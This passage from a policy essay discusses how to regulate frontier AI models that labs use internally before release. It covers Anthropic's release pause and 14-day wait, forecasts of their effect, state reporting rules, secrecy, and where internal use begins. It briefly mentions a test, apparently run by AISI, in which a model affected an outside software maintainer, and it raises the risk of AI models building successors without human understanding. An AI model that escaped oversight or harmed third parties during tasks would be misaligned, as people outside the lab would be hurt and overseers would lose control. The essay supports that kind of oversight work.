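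Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described steps the company had already taken towards them. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making later models more capable.

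The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei stresses that no incident prompted the delay, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

The 14-day wait may matter more than the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. These estimates are very uncertain. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project,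 wants a much longer slowdown.

The pause on releases protects the public from misuse, but it can also leave the public knowing less about the most capable models, because a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model while it stays inside the company. A developer that never releases a model may never have to publish a report on it.

Anthropic also lets outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They could see how it uses unreleased models and whether it keeps to the 14 days. However, the company made these commitments itself and can drop them.

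### The case for starting at first internal use

Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. He would also let the government block internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports both ideas.

The main argument for duties before public release is that a model can affect people who don't use it. The software maintainer in AISI's test was a stranger to both AISI and Anthropic. A laboratory's own agents may work with live code and internet access for hours at a time, in far more runs than any test. They may also help build the next model. If an internal model writes faulty code for filtering training data, the fault can end up in a successor with hundreds of millions of users, and testing that successor may not reveal where the fault came from.

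The quarterly summaries in California and Illinois address this risk, but slowly. A laboratory that starts using a model the day after sending a summary may not have to tell the state about it for three months. Anthropic's three unreleased models date from August, September and November, so a laboratory could replace a model before officials have read about it. Laboratories must also summarise "any assessment" of risk from internal use, which leaves them with little to report if they have done few assessments.

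#### Secrecy

Laboratories can reasonably object that reports on unreleased models would reveal their progress to competitors or help thieves decide what to steal. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that when Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, he admitted that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged shared safety measures more urgent.

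The objection is much stronger against publication than against a confidential report. Illinois exempts summaries on internal use from its freedom of information law and gives access only to officials who need them. It also lets developers restrict auditors' notes and require them to read documents on the premises. Reports held by a state agency can still be leaked or stolen, so they should leave out technical details that officials don't need.

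Confidentiality also makes it harder for the public to check a developer's claims. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a non-profit evaluator, notes that Anthropic's risk report relied substantially on evidence the company hadn't published, including internal tests and its monitoring for faster research. METR could see some of that evidence, but everyone else has to trust METR or Anthropic.

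#### Research speed

A waiting period can slow research considerably. Amodei suggests that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models. If a laboratory produced such a model every six weeks, a 60-day wait would end more than two weeks after the next model was ready, so researchers could never legally use their newest model to improve the one after it.

The wait is partly meant to prevent models from building their successors without human understanding, which Amodei wants to avoid. But a laboratory that waits alone may fall behind. He writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day wait could erase a leader's whole advantage. This is a good reason to impose long waits by law on all developers at once, though a US law would not bind laboratories in China.

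Most of the other duties need not delay research much. A laboratory can record the date staff start using a model, keep logs and tell a regulator within a week while research continues. The risk assessment has to come first, but staff can test the model in a sealed environment in the meantime. Safety researchers need early access to find faults, and Anthropic's 14-day wait allows this because it applies only to capabilities research.

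#### Unclear boundaries

The hardest objection is that nobody can say exactly when internal use begins. Researchers try out half-trained versions of a model every day, and a researcher may keep a bug fix that one of these versions wrote. State law refers to using a model "extensively" inside the company but doesn't define the word, so two laboratories could reasonably date the start of internal use months apart.

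Anthropic's 14-day wait has a similar problem, because somebody must decide which research is about capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to draw that line for limits on computing. They concede that the edges are too fuzzy for a perfect definition, so they accept some overreach. They count doubtful work as capabilities research and ignore activities that use little computing, so that companies gain less by relabelling what they do.

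For internal use, the duties could similarly begin when a model's output first enters code, data or decisions that remain in use after the experiment, or when the model can first act on systems outside the laboratory. Asking a half-trained model questions and throwing away the answers would still count as development. A model would be in use if it writes production code or takes a cyber test with a live internet connection, even if the laboratory calls the test an evaluation.

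One difficult case is a model that grades another's answers during training. Its judgements permanently shape the second model, so under this rule almost every large training run would involve internal use. Laboratories could fairly object to filing a report for each run. A single entry per model would be enough, giving the date the rule first applied to it, the kinds of work it does and the systems it can reach. Developers could add these entries to the summaries they already send to California every three months, and send the first entry for a new model within a week.
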